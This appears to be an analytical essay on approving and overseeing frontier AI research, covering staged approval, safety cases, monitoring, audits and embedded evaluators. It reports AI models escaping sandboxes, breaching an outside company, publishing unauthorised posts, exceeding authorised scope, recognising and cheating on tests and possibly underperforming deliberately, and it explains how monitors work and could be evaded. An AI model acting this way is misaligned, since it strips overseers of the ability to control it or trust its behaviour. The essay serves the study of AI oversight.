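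According to View from the Wing, FAA officials tried to give the certificates back in August 2023. The blog says the Department of Transportation's inspector general later criticised them for using no objective criteria. Problems found in 737 inspections had been increasing, and the case for the 787 rested on only three inspections. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, and the attempt stalled. This account is second-hand, but the mistake it describes is easy to make. If the centre doesn't decide in advance what evidence would justify returning a power, the decision may depend on how tired people are of the restriction.

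The FAA was more careful the next time it delegated. The FAA (2025) announced limited delegation for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from September 29, 2025, with Boeing and the FAA issuing certificates on alternate weeks. This freed some FAA inspectors to look for problems earlier in production and let the agency compare Boeing's weeks with its own. Over eight months, it saw "comparable production quality findings" in both, and it allowed Boeing to issue the certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from July 20, 2026.

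Scripps News' *FAA will allow Boeing to resume certifying planes* (2026) described the FAA's decision as giving Boeing responsibility for certifying all of its 737 MAX and 787 planes. According to Airways, a trade publication, the decision covers individual aircraft and not the type designs. View from the Wing reports that Boeing can't independently approve the MAX 7 or MAX 10, two versions of the 737 MAX. The FAA continues to inspect and audit production.

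The alternating weeks were a sensible but imperfect test. Boeing presumably knew whose week it was, and may have been more careful than usual while it was trying to get the power back. The FAA's announcement doesn't give how many faults either side found. If both sides tended to overlook the same fault, their findings would still have matched. Eight months of routine certificates also can't show whether Boeing's staff would speak up about a rare and expensive design problem, which is where delegation failed before the crashes.

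An AI company could run a similar trial by letting local approvers and the central committee take alternate weeks on the same kind of request. The trial would work best for containment settings, where both can compare a job with an approved sandbox. A new training method has no approved version to compare it with, so if the two made different decisions, the company might not know which was right.

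## How would staged approval work?

The FAA let Boeing issue the certificates on alternate weeks for eight months before letting it issue all of them. Staged approval applies the same idea to a research project. The team starts with something small enough that a failure would do little damage, and the central body lets it do more only if the results justify it. A pilot can give the reviewer information that even a longer application form couldn't, because nobody can be sure how a model will behave until it has had some of the training.

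Suppose one RL run in ten would turn out to be dangerous. A small pilot gives a warning in 70 per cent of the dangerous cases and a false alarm in 10 per cent of the safe ones. After a clean pilot,

chance that the run is dangerous = (0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 3.6%

A second test of the same quality would cut this from 3.6 to 1.2 per cent if its mistakes were independent of the pilot's. If both made the same mistakes, the figure wouldn't change, so a new stage helps only if it can reveal something that the previous one couldn't. Extra stages also delay good work. With two independent tests, 19 per cent of safe runs would set off at least one false alarm.

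### OpenAI's three stages

In November 2026, OpenAI explained how its protections change as a model moves from research to internal use and then to release. At each stage, the company evaluates both the model and its safeguards, and the board's Safety and Security Committee may oversee the decision to advance.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections | What the stage can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
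| Research | A sandbox with no live internet | Isolation from other computers and networks, and monitoring | How the model behaves in tests, how easily monitors can follow it, and whether strong models can break out |
| Internal deployment | More of the internet, Slack, code and internal systems | The model's alignment, controls in the surrounding software, and live monitoring | How it behaves during real work |
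| External deployment | Whatever customers connect it to | Alignment and software controls, with monitoring in most settings | How it behaves with many more people and tasks |

During research, OpenAI doesn't yet trust a model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its developers intend. The company therefore relies on containment and has its strongest models attack that containment continuously. These models try to reach the internet or contact agents they should be isolated from. Once employees use a model for ordinary work, it has to read messages and change code, so containment can't restrict it as much. IT之家 reports that OpenAI then watches mainly for models that get around security limits, leak data or send sensitive information to unauthorised places.

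The move to internal use is probably the hardest to justify. The company has to rely less on the sandbox and more on the model's alignment, but much of its evidence of that alignment comes from inside the sandbox. A model that never misused Slack during research may never have had access to it. So internal deployment also has to start small, with few users and an easy way to withdraw the model.

OpenAI did this with the long-running model whose failures it discovered during limited internal use. It built new tests from those failures. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and it trained them to do better. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. Several weeks after restoring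 access, OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

This is good evidence that an early stage can produce better tests for a later one. It is weaker evidence that the tests are now good enough, because OpenAI judged its own results, gave no counts and mostly replayed failures it already knew about. The early stage also did some damage. The model published an unauthorised post describing a new training method. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries in a public competition cited it. The method only helped to train a small language model in fewer steps, but closing the post would have been too late if it had described how to make a weapon.

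### What goes into a safety case

A single RL run can change a model greatly while it is still in the research stage, so OpenAI also wants a check on the run itself. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that older safety frameworks had concentrated on deploying finished models. According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he said OpenAI now wrote safety cases before any frontier RL run that it expected to improve a model's abilities meaningfully. OpenAI therefore had to predict the improvement to decide whether a run needed a safety case. Its guidelines, published later that month, remove the need for that prediction by covering every frontier RL run.

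The Indian Express describes what OpenAI wants these safety cases to cover. Teams should clean their training data, with agents and by hand, so that they don't reward the model for cheating. Graders should penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, but automated graders shouldn't see the model's written reasoning. If a grader punished bad intentions there, the model might learn to stop writing them down and still act on them. Teams should also use copies of the model saved during training to attack the sandbox and every service the model could reach. They should store transcripts so that nobody can alter them.

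IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports two further recommendations for when something goes wrong. The affected run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. Companies should also be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading other models, so that they can undo its influence. Without records of these uses, the model's mistakes would remain in other projects after the run stopped.

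*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments about deploying a system in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies them to development, including training and fine-tuning. Either kind of argument holds only for the context it covers, so a model that moves to a new stage needs a new argument.

The following invented safety case is for the full RL run that the fictional team wants to start.

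| Part | What the team writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model will not cause serious harm outside the company during this run. |
| Argument | The sandbox blocks outside connections. If the model finds a way out, a monitor will raise an alert and staff will stop the run before serious harm occurs. |
| Evidence | A strong model spent two weeks trying to escape and failed. The monitor caught 48 of 50 staged escape attempts. In a drill, staff stopped the job in four minutes. |
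| Assumptions | The run uses only the services tested. The trained model will not be much better at escaping than the model that tested the sandbox. The staged attempts resemble real ones. |

The committee can check the assumptions by asking for a list of every service the job uses and having someone test each one. Those tests would reveal that the package library connects to the internet. The original application made the same mistake, but it simply stated that the sandbox had no internet connection, so nothing prompted anyone to ask what that depended on.

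The committee should also ask whether the protections could fail together. If the chance of an escape during the run is one in 100 and the monitor misses 4 per cent of escapes, the chance of an undetected escape is one in 2,500, assuming the two failures are independent. But a model clever enough to escape may also be clever enough to avoid the monitor, in which case the true chance could be much closer to one in 100.

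*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system whose safety they have to argue for. If the boundary is too narrow, nobody is responsible for some risks, and if it is too wide, the engineers have to answer for things they can't control. The fictional team might leave the library outside its boundary because another team runs it, and that other team might never have considered that an AI model could attack the library. OpenAI's advice to test every service the model could interact with is a sensible response to this problem.

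Long, a doctoral student in safety assurance, doubts that engineering methods will be enough for advanced AI, because applying them raises unsolved scientific questions about how such systems work. Engineers usually argue that a system is safe under specified conditions and in its intended use, but an agent that looks for ways around its limits may create conditions nobody specified. This objection applies more to a broad claim that a model is safe than to a narrow claim about a sandbox, which engineers can test without fully understanding the model inside.

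### The assumptions behind the tests

Before companies were writing safety cases for RL runs, *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) listed ten assumptions behind safety arguments that rely on tests of a model's abilities. Three concern existing models, and seven concern predictions about future ones. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought testers might be able to justify several of the assumptions for misuse by people but not for harm by a model acting on its own.

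| Assumption | For misuse by people | For a model acting on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Testers have considered every relevant danger | Perhaps, if they can find everything an attacker could find | Much harder, because the model may notice routes that people don't |
| A model that fails the test tasks can't do the real harm | Perhaps, with enough expert knowledge | Unclear, because the model may find a method that doesn't need those skills |
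| Testers have brought out the model's full ability | Perhaps, if they have better access than attackers would | Unclear, because the model may deliberately do badly |
| Warning signs appear early enough to stop in time | No rigorous justification at present | No rigorous justification at present |

Staged approval depends most on the last of these. A company that plans to stop when it sees an early form of a dangerous ability assumes that such a form exists, and that the next training step won't take the model straight from harmless to dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart knew of no method for predicting whether there would be a gap between the early form and the dangerous one, or how large it would be.

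One proposal would have regulators require developers to publish their assumptions, where safe, and justify them to outside experts. Development should stop if tests showed unacceptable danger or the justifications were inadequate. Applied strictly, this could stop most frontier work, since many of the assumptions had no adequate justification. Supporters of a halt might accept that, but a company that wanted to continue would have to base its safety case on something other than the model's inability to do harm.

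By 2026, OpenAI had partly done so. It could not credibly argue that its models were incapable of hacking after they had broken into other companies' systems. Its newer safety cases rely on containing the model, monitoring it and training it to behave, so they need fewer assumptions about what the model can't do. But they make other assumptions, for example that the monitor works on behaviour it has not encountered before.

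There has also been some progress on the original list. OpenAI says that when a model improved on tests built from real failures, it also behaved more safely in use, which suggests that those tests measure something relevant. But the company also concluded from this experience that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so it now largely agrees with Barnett and Thiergart that testers can't think of every danger. Its response is to continue with limited, monitored use. That is reasonable when the first failure is likely to be small, but it doesn't address their concern that the first failure could be catastrophic.

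### When a clean result misleads

Even a well-designed early stage can give false comfort if the model's abilities change quickly. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on an early version of the policy, cites research on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. That ability emerged fully within a fivefold increase in computing power and substantially changed models' risks. The commentary infers that a model's risks could change within a threefold increase or less. A company that tested after every fourfold increase could miss the whole change, while one that tested after every doubling would get at least one test during it. Because more frequent tests narrow the gap but can't remove it, the company should also build containment for a model somewhat stronger than the one it expects.

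A small run may also be too short to show a problem. OpenAI's long-running model needed an hour to find the weakness in its sandbox, so a 30-minute test would have looked clean. Suppose a model finds a way out once in every 100 hours of work on average. Then

chance of at least one escape = 1 − e^(−hours / 100)

where e is about 2.718. A pilot with ten hours of agent work has a 10 per cent chance of revealing the problem. In a full run with 1,000 hours, an escape is almost certain. If the company adds a 100-hour stage between them, the chance of seeing an escape before the full run rises to about two in three. The calculation assumes a constant rate, but RL training may make the model better at escaping as the run goes on. For this reason, approval for the full run should probably cover a limited number of hours at a time, with another look at the results before each extension.

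In August, OpenAI used smaller runs to gather evidence before starting its largest RL run. METR is due to assess alignment and monitoring in that run, according to ITPro. If METR can compare it with the smaller runs, the comparison might show how well the early evidence predicted what happened in the largest.

Test recognition is harder to deal with because a larger pilot may not help. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat on evaluations and learn when someone is evaluating them (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). In the example at the start of this section, the pilot gave a warning for 70 per cent of dangerous runs. Suppose dangerous models recognised the pilot and behaved well, and that rate fell to 10 per cent, the same as the false alarm rate for safe models. A clean result would then leave the chance of danger unchanged at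 one in ten.

OpenAI's guidelines call for teams to track how often a model recognises that it is being tested and to set a rate at which the run is blocked. This works only if the company can measure recognition. If training discouraged the model from mentioning that it was in a test, the measured rate might fall even though the model recognised tests as often as before.

Another response is to make tests more realistic. In June 2026, OpenAI described a method called Deployment Simulation, in which a new model answers replayed earlier conversations, with protections for users' privacy. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026), a short unsigned summary, reports OpenAI's claims that the method improved its risk estimates and made models less likely to realise they were in a test. For coding agents, the company simulates the tools so that the model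 can't affect live systems. Old conversations are probably a good guide to ordinary use, but they are a poorer guide to what a new agent would do with abilities that no earlier model had.

### Who writes the case and who can refuse it

The fictional team wrote its own safety case and wants its run to go ahead. It also chose the 50 staged escapes and could have chosen easy ones. The team knows the work best, so a central reviewer couldn't write the whole case instead and has to correct for the team's bias some other way.

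OpenAI recommends that several senior managers review each safety case and that any of them can veto the run. IT之家 lists the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist as examples. If three reviewers each had an independent 40 per cent chance of missing a serious flaw, all three would miss it about 6 per cent of the time. If they all relied on the same summary, that figure could be close to 40 per cent. Individual vetoes would also block more safe runs. If each reviewer independently refused one safe run in ten by mistake, together they would block 27 per cent of safe runs.

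Two of the three examples are research leaders, who may share the team's enthusiasm. OpenAI also wants the leaders responsible for a run to be accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. This gives them a reason to take safety seriously before the run, but it could also encourage them to describe an incident as minor afterwards, unless someone else decides how serious it was.

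Outside assessors could correct for some of this. For a pilot assessment at OpenAI, Apollo Research is sending a team of six for four months, according to thezvi. The team will examine four claims:

- training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' safeguards;
- strong tests do not bring out such behaviour;
- the model has not attempted it during internal use;
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

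The claims are specific enough for Apollo to look for counterexamples, and the third is about what happened in actual use. But Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Four months is also a long time for a company that releases models every few weeks or months, so some findings may come too late for the models they cover.

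Before the November agreements, testers often had much less time. In July, some told Axios that they were getting days with a model instead of weeks, and many shared a single connection with strict usage limits. Good tests are also expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said that a harder cybersecurity test would require unpublished software flaws that cost $50,000 to $100,000 each, or $1 million to $2 million for twenty. Chan thought the deadlines were short and access was limited because companies let testers in voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with the companies. If a company sets a release date first and then fits in the testing, its final stage has little chance of changing the decision.

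Pressure to approve grows as a project nears completion, even if everyone correctly ignores money already spent. Suppose a run costs $100 million, should bring in $120 million and has an expected cost to other people of $30 million. Before it starts, the expected result is a loss of $10 million, so a reviewer should refuse. If nobody discovers the danger until the company has spent $90 million, only $10 million of the cost remains, and finishing now looks $80 million better than stopping. Companies should therefore look for the most serious problems first, before they have spent much. They should also decide before the run which results would end it, because they will be tempted to reinterpret a bad result later.

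Written conditions may not be enough if the people applying them don't take them seriously. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches, resigned in 2026 because he thought AI companies weren't nearly careful enough. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he argued that the underlying problem was the companies' culture rather than particular rules. Robinson saw the evidence behind releases up close, but his is one person's judgement of a large organisation.

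OpenAI, by contrast, held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October 2026. In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November, OpenAI cited Astra as an example of holding back a model that needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

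This is the clearest case so far of a stage stopping a product after most of the work was done, when the pressure to approve should have been strongest. The decision fits the purpose of OpenAI's scheme, since a model that exceeds its permissions is especially risky once customers connect it to their own systems. But it came soon after the summer's attacks and two pauses, when another incident would have been unusually damaging for the company. It also shows only that the last stage worked, and that stage doesn't address the dangers of training and testing, which come earlier.

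### Thresholds shared between companies

A company that stops a model at one of its own gates may lose customers to a rival with weaker ones. On November 30, 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed common gates for the industry in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted limits on how far AI can surpass people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards to pass each capability threshold. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the proposal followed an essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had called on developers to agree on how to measure progress and how much monitoring must improve at each threshold.

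OpenAI suggests using perplexity, alongside other evaluations, to set the thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that gives two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4 on them, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ and has begun publishing its models' progress on the measure.

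Perplexity would suit a central reviewer because an outsider with access to the finished model can calculate it without knowing how researchers built the model. Companies would have to use the same text and count its words in the same way. They would also have to keep the text secret, because a model that had seen it in training would appear more capable than it was. That error would at least trigger the safeguards too early rather than too late, but a company could delay them by testing only a weaker version of its model.

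OpenAI wants the decision at the first threshold to depend on monitorability, meaning how reliably monitors can detect mistakes and unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. More capable models have become harder to monitor, so this requirement would fall on the developers with the most advanced models. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. In September he had said that companies could begin work on safety assurances without waiting for new laws or an exemption from antitrust rules, which restrict agreements between competitors.

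Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, so it suits the training of a basic language model much better than it suits RL. An RL run can teach a model to use tools, or to keep working for days, without making it any better at predicting the next word. The fictional team's run could therefore make its model considerably more dangerous while leaving it below the same perplexity threshold. The approvers would not detect this unless the "other evaluations" tested how long the model would keep trying to get past an obstacle.

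## How can a central body check work it has not watched?

The fictional engineer's line about permissions was true when he wrote it, but he later opened the grader's files. A committee that approved the run because of that line, or left the decision to someone closer to the team, would still need a way to learn of the change. It could audit a sample of jobs, place evaluators inside the company, use software to monitor every job, or rely on staff to report problems.

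| Method | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss | Whom it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled audits | How common a bad habit is | Rare disasters | Whoever keeps the list of jobs and their records |
| Embedded evaluators | Whether internal evidence supports a safety claim | Work outside the agreed scope | The company that grants access |
| Automated monitoring | Suspicious actions by models, sometimes within minutes | Unfamiliar behaviour, and jobs without a monitor | The people who build the monitor and answer its alerts |
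| Incident and staff reports | Problems that nobody had thought to look for | Dangers that staff consider normal or are afraid to mention | Employees, and managers who don't punish them |

### What a random sample finds

If auditors pick workflows at random and always recognise a broken rule, the formula for sampling comprehension audits gives the chance of finding at least one violation.

| Workflows that break the rule | 50 checks | 150 checks |
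|---|---|---|
| 2 in 100 | 64% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 1.5% |

Random audits detect common problems much more reliably than rare ones, even when the rare ones are disastrous. If teams often leave temporary permissions open, a random sample of 150 workflows would probably show it. The same sample would almost certainly miss a flaw that gives a model a route out of its sandbox but occurs in only one workflow in 10,000. Auditors would need to check about 30,000 workflows for a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

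Real auditors also miss some violations. If they recognise only half of the violations they look at, the 95 per cent in the table falls to 78 per cent. They also need a complete list of jobs to choose from, since they can't pick a job that nobody registered. OpenAI's Control Room could help, because its list of identity numbers should include every research job that gets model output through it.

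Auditors are more likely to find dangerous work if they focus on the workflows that look riskiest. Suppose a company has 10,000 workflows and one is dangerous. The auditors pick out the 500 that look riskiest, perhaps because they have new outside connections, and there is an 80 per cent chance that the dangerous one is among them. If they check 150 of the 500, they have a 24 per cent chance of finding it. But teams that learn the criteria can try to stay out of the risky group, and a targeted sample doesn't show how common a problem is across the company. It therefore makes sense to choose some audits at random and target the rest.

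Audits can also change behaviour before anyone finds a violation. If the central body audits 150 of 10,000 workflows at random, a team that runs 40 workflows has about a 45 per cent chance of being audited at least once. That gives the team a reason to fix a careless routine. It does much less to deter a single shortcut, because the workflow containing it has only a 1.5 per cent chance of being audited.

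### What OpenAI's monitors detected

Monitoring software can check every job, not just a sample. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, classifiers at OpenAI inspect a model's internal activity for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's tool use, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. The system looks for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to get around safeguards.

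OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* describes the alert target as 30 minutes from the concerning activity itself. That would be stricter, because under the first version the 30 minutes start only when the software detects a concern. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20 per cent to computing costs.

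The company has published detection times for two incidents. It replayed the recorded activity from the July attack through its expanded system, which alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox. Business Today reports that this was more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. The September escape set off an alert within 15 minutes.

These figures all come from OpenAI. The replay was also a favourable test, because the company expanded its monitoring after studying the attack, and recorded agents can't change their behaviour to avoid a monitor. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company's product guardrails would have recognised the activity as unsafe, but they weren't applied to the test. The September alert is better evidence, because the monitors caught a real escape during training. Neither case shows how many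 problems the monitors miss or how often they raise false alarms.

False alarms matter because dangerous actions are rare. If *p* is the share of actions that are dangerous, *d* the share of those that the monitor flags, and *a* the share of harmless actions that it flags by mistake, then

share of alerts that are real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*a*)

Suppose one action in a million is dangerous, and the monitor flags 99 per cent of the dangerous actions and one in 1,000 of the harmless ones. Then only about one alert in 1,000 is real. A second check that dismisses 99 per cent of the false alarms, and none of the real ones, raises this to about one in 11. Companies therefore have good reason to filter alerts through several layers of software before staff review them, although each layer can also dismiss a real warning.

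A monitor that looks for dangerous actions will miss some weaknesses in the research. For example, a good safety score proves little if the tests resemble the training data, but the monitor won't detect this because no model has done anything suspicious. Someone has to examine how the team chose its tests to find the problem.

### The September pledges and the first pilots

Embedded evaluators could check the work for a central body. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators access like an employee's, and Altman pledged on September 12 that OpenAI would do the same. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence", but its published principles for assessors also asked for time to fix problems before publication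 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

Anthropic and OpenAI were less generous in the negotiations. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks as saying that, on October 5, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. By October 8, Anthropic's position seemed to have softened. Anthropic disputed that this description applied to all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

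On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. METR is in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly.

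OpenAI named its four assessors a month later. The table compares some of the terms at both companies.

| Evaluator | What it can examine | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, six people | Most of what the company's risk assessment teams can see | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The part of one risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic must approve publication |
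| Apollo at OpenAI, six people for four months | Selected models, training data and flagged behaviour | OpenAI can request redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and many past transcripts | No results about internal-only models, and OpenAI can request redactions |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The work was due to start in early December, with a fuller assessment planned for early 2027. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and it will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment of its largest RL run would be narrower than METR had proposed.

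thezvi points out that none of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is probably the most important gap for a body that has delegated approval. The assessments examine what models do and whether tests and monitors would catch it. A central reviewer needs that information too, but it wouldn't show whether teams kept to the conditions of their approvals. METR's agreement with Anthropic looks more useful here because it allows findings about the company's practices as well as its models.

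Brundage and others (2026) proposed four assurance levels for such work, ranging from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive its auditors. OpenAI's pilots seem much closer to the bottom of that scale. METR's broader access at Anthropic provides more assurance, but a company could still try to hide something by keeping it out of the systems that METR uses.

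### Reports of incidents and concerns

Employees sometimes notice problems that neither an auditor nor a monitor was looking for, as did the researcher who found the successful attempts oddly short. A company can also learn from accidents that nearly happened. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that developers report these near misses, along with actual harms and cases where internal safety procedures failed or were not used. The paper notes that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 2,000 reports, covers only tangible harms from deployed systems.

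Under their proposal, governments would get details of training runs as well as information about risks and protections. Other developers and independent experts would get only the information about risks and protections, and developers would have to contribute reports to receive any. This would give companies a reason to take part without handing their training methods to competitors. The government office would still need people who understood the reports. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out California's SB 53, lists how to sort through incident information as one of the decisions the state has to make early.

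The number of near misses that staff report is a poor measure of safety. Suppose a company has 20 near misses in a year and staff report 30 per cent of them. The next year it has 10, and staff report 80 per cent. The count rises from 6 to 8 even though the company has become safer. A central body that treats every increase as a failure will teach people to report less. If staff have come to see a danger as normal, as with the foam that struck the shuttle Columbia, they may not report it.

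Fear can also keep employees quiet. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages. OpenAI disputed his account and said it remained committed to working with outside assessors. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, but an employee who thinks Balesni may be right has a reason to stay quiet, whatever OpenAI's motive was.

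More surveillance could make the work harder to check. Critics want OpenAI's assessors to have access to its internal Slack, which would probably reveal doubts that never reach a safety case, at least at first. But once employees expected outsiders and managers to read their messages, they might discuss their doubts somewhere else. The companies have also considered having their own employees observe embedded evaluators, which would discourage candid interviews.

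Watching the agents closely and the people lightly would avoid some of this. Agents now do much of the work and, unlike people, don't need to feel safe to leave a record. Their transcripts include what researchers typed, so a company should also limit who can read them and keep them out of performance reviews. Interviewing people privately is better than reading their messages. METR proposed such interviews in October, but Apollo's terms at OpenAI restrict them.

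### Can evaluators stay independent?

A company that lets evaluators in voluntarily can decline to invite them back. It also chooses which evaluators to invite, so there is reason to doubt even an honest report, because the company may have passed over a harsher evaluator. METR (2026) disclosed in June that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post about GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The disclosure helps readers judge the post, but doesn't show them what METR might have written without that condition.

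Financial ties create another conflict of interest. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting company that already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will also fund Accenture's work directly. Transluce, by contrast, takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and approves the staff.

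There is some evidence that evaluators will criticize the companies that host them. In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI research and found that this part did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought a staff survey cited in the report provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. The criticism evidently didn't end the relationship, since Anthropic gave METR much deeper access five months later. But we can't tell from one case what would happen if a finding threatened to delay a valuable model.

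The most reliable remedy would be for someone other than the company to choose the evaluator and guarantee it access. A law could do this, but SB 53 mostly leaves protections to the companies and gives government bodies power to verify the companies' claims. *Trust but Verify* reports that SB 53 had inspired a similar framework in Illinois by November 2026, and concludes that California still needs stronger institutions for evaluation and assessment. Even California's law on independent AI audits would add much less independence if companies could hire the auditor they expected to be most lenient. The White House Accord, signed in September, doesn't solve this problem because companies joined it voluntarily.

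### Secret material and scarce experts

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some evidence private. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that safety information can help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets, such as how the company trains its models. Reviewers may need the same information to judge a risk, so a redaction that protects a trade secret can also hide a weakness.

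This objection applies more strongly to publishing evidence than to showing it to a central reviewer. Transluce can't publish results about OpenAI's internal-only models, but the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will receive Transluce's complete findings. The committee could therefore act on evidence the public never sees. Outsiders would have to trust the committee, which is harder if its decisions are also secret.

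Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, propose a way to keep evidence confidential without simply taking the company's word. They wrote it for papers at an AI conference, but a safety committee could use the same rules:

- If publishing the evidence is safe, anyone should be able to repeat the test.
- If publication is too risky, a confidential panel or approved auditors examine the evidence. The public gets a summary, the reasons for the redactions and a statement of what the reviewers examined.
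- If even confidential review isn't feasible, the claim can provide context, but nobody may use it to show that protections are adequate or that a model is below a danger threshold.

The last rule is the most useful for approving research. If the fictional team said its sandbox was too secret for any outside reviewer to inspect, the committee would have to treat the sandbox as untested. The team could keep the sandbox secret, but it would need other evidence to get the run approved.

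Vishwarupe and colleagues want several qualified organisations to host the confidential reviews, which they call a federated arrangement. A central body could send evidence about biological risks to one host and evidence about sandboxes to another, then combine their conclusions. This would let a few specialists serve several companies. But secrets could leak from more places, and somebody would still have to notice a danger arising from two parts reviewed separately.

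Experts are scarce. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. The investigators of the July attack had even less capacity, with only six days on site at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones. One measure under discussion to protect companies' secrets would make the shortage worse by stopping evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

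Six people can still do useful work if they test a few important claims instead of trying to inspect everything. Their report should describe those claims and not certify the whole company. A central body could also give them random audit results and staff reports, so they spend less time finding where to start.

### AI systems as reviewers

AI could read far more than any group of evaluators, and the July investigators relied on it heavily because there was so much material. They acknowledged that their AI agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' analyses were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". They still produced a public account of the attack, so AI review can be useful even when it is unreliable. But they had experts to question the results, and a company that used AI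 review to save money on experts might not.

An AI reviewer may also share the faults of the model it reviews, especially if the same company trained both in similar ways. Suppose each reviewer misses 10 per cent of serious problems. If their mistakes were independent, two reviewers would both miss only 1 per cent. If instead half of each reviewer's misses came from a blind spot that all the reviewers share, two would both miss about 5.3 per cent, and adding more could never bring the figure below 5 per cent. Using models from different developers would help only if their blind spots differed.

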